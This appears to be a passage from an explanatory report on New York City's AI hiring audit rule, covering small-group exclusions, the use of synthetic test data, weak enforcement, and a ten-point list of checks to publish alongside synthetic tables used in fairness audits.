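An audit can miss even group differences. When calculating the ratios, the auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the published summary must justify this and give the group's size and selection rate. In the rule's example with 2,571 applicants, the only combined group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American women, at 0.789. There are only 17 of them, or 0.7% of applicants, so the auditor could exclude them. The ratio is very uncertain with so few people, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90.

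Auditors must normally use historical data from the tool's actual use. They may use "test data" only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The rule defines test data as any data that isn't historical data, so it includes synthetic records. If auditors use test data, the summary must explain why and describe how the data were generated and obtained. The summary does not have to compare the test data with real applicants.

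This exception could lead an employer to repeat the mistake in the Randstad example. An employer with 200 past applicants could fit a generator to their records and draw 20,000 synthetic ones. The audit's results would appear statistically significant, but the synthetic records would contain no more information about real applicants than the original 200. The ratios would also depend on how well the generator reproduced the relationship between group membership and the tool's inputs, which is one of the harder things to preserve.

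The law has had limited force. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. Employers do not have to act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. A New York State audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

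### Checks to publish with a synthetic table

Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, argue that anyone who discloses where synthetic data came from should also disclose the assumptions behind them. For a table meant to replace real records, these include which statistical properties the publisher chose to preserve. They warn that privacy methods tend to reduce accuracy most for underrepresented groups, so an overall score is not enough.

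An auditor would need more specific information. The publisher should compare the synthetic table with real records that the generator did not use, and add noise to the results where they could reveal something about a small group. If the table is differentially private, these results use up privacy budget too. The publisher should report:

1. The type of generator, its privacy setting, the combinations of columns it was designed to preserve, and any categories it merged or dropped.
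2. The number of real records in total and in each protected group, so that users don't base their margins of error on the number of synthetic rows.
3. Each group gap in the real and synthetic tables, with its sign, next to the difference between two random samples of real records.
4. Conditional gaps for named combinations, such as sex and decision at each branch, with the number of people in each and the largest errors as well as the average.
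5. The results of situation testing, and consistency if the publisher uses it, for tables of equal size with the same column scaling. The distances between neighbours should accompany them.
6. The approval gaps and flip rates of a few fixed models, run on both real and synthetic applicants.
7. The share of records that are impossible or contradictory, both as generated and after changing the protected attribute.
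8. Whether records that belong together, such as applications to the same employer, are still linked, and how often linked decisions agree in each table.
9. How much all these results vary when the publisher refits the generator with different random seeds.
10. Which kinds of audit the table cannot support, and how an auditor can get a question answered from the real records.
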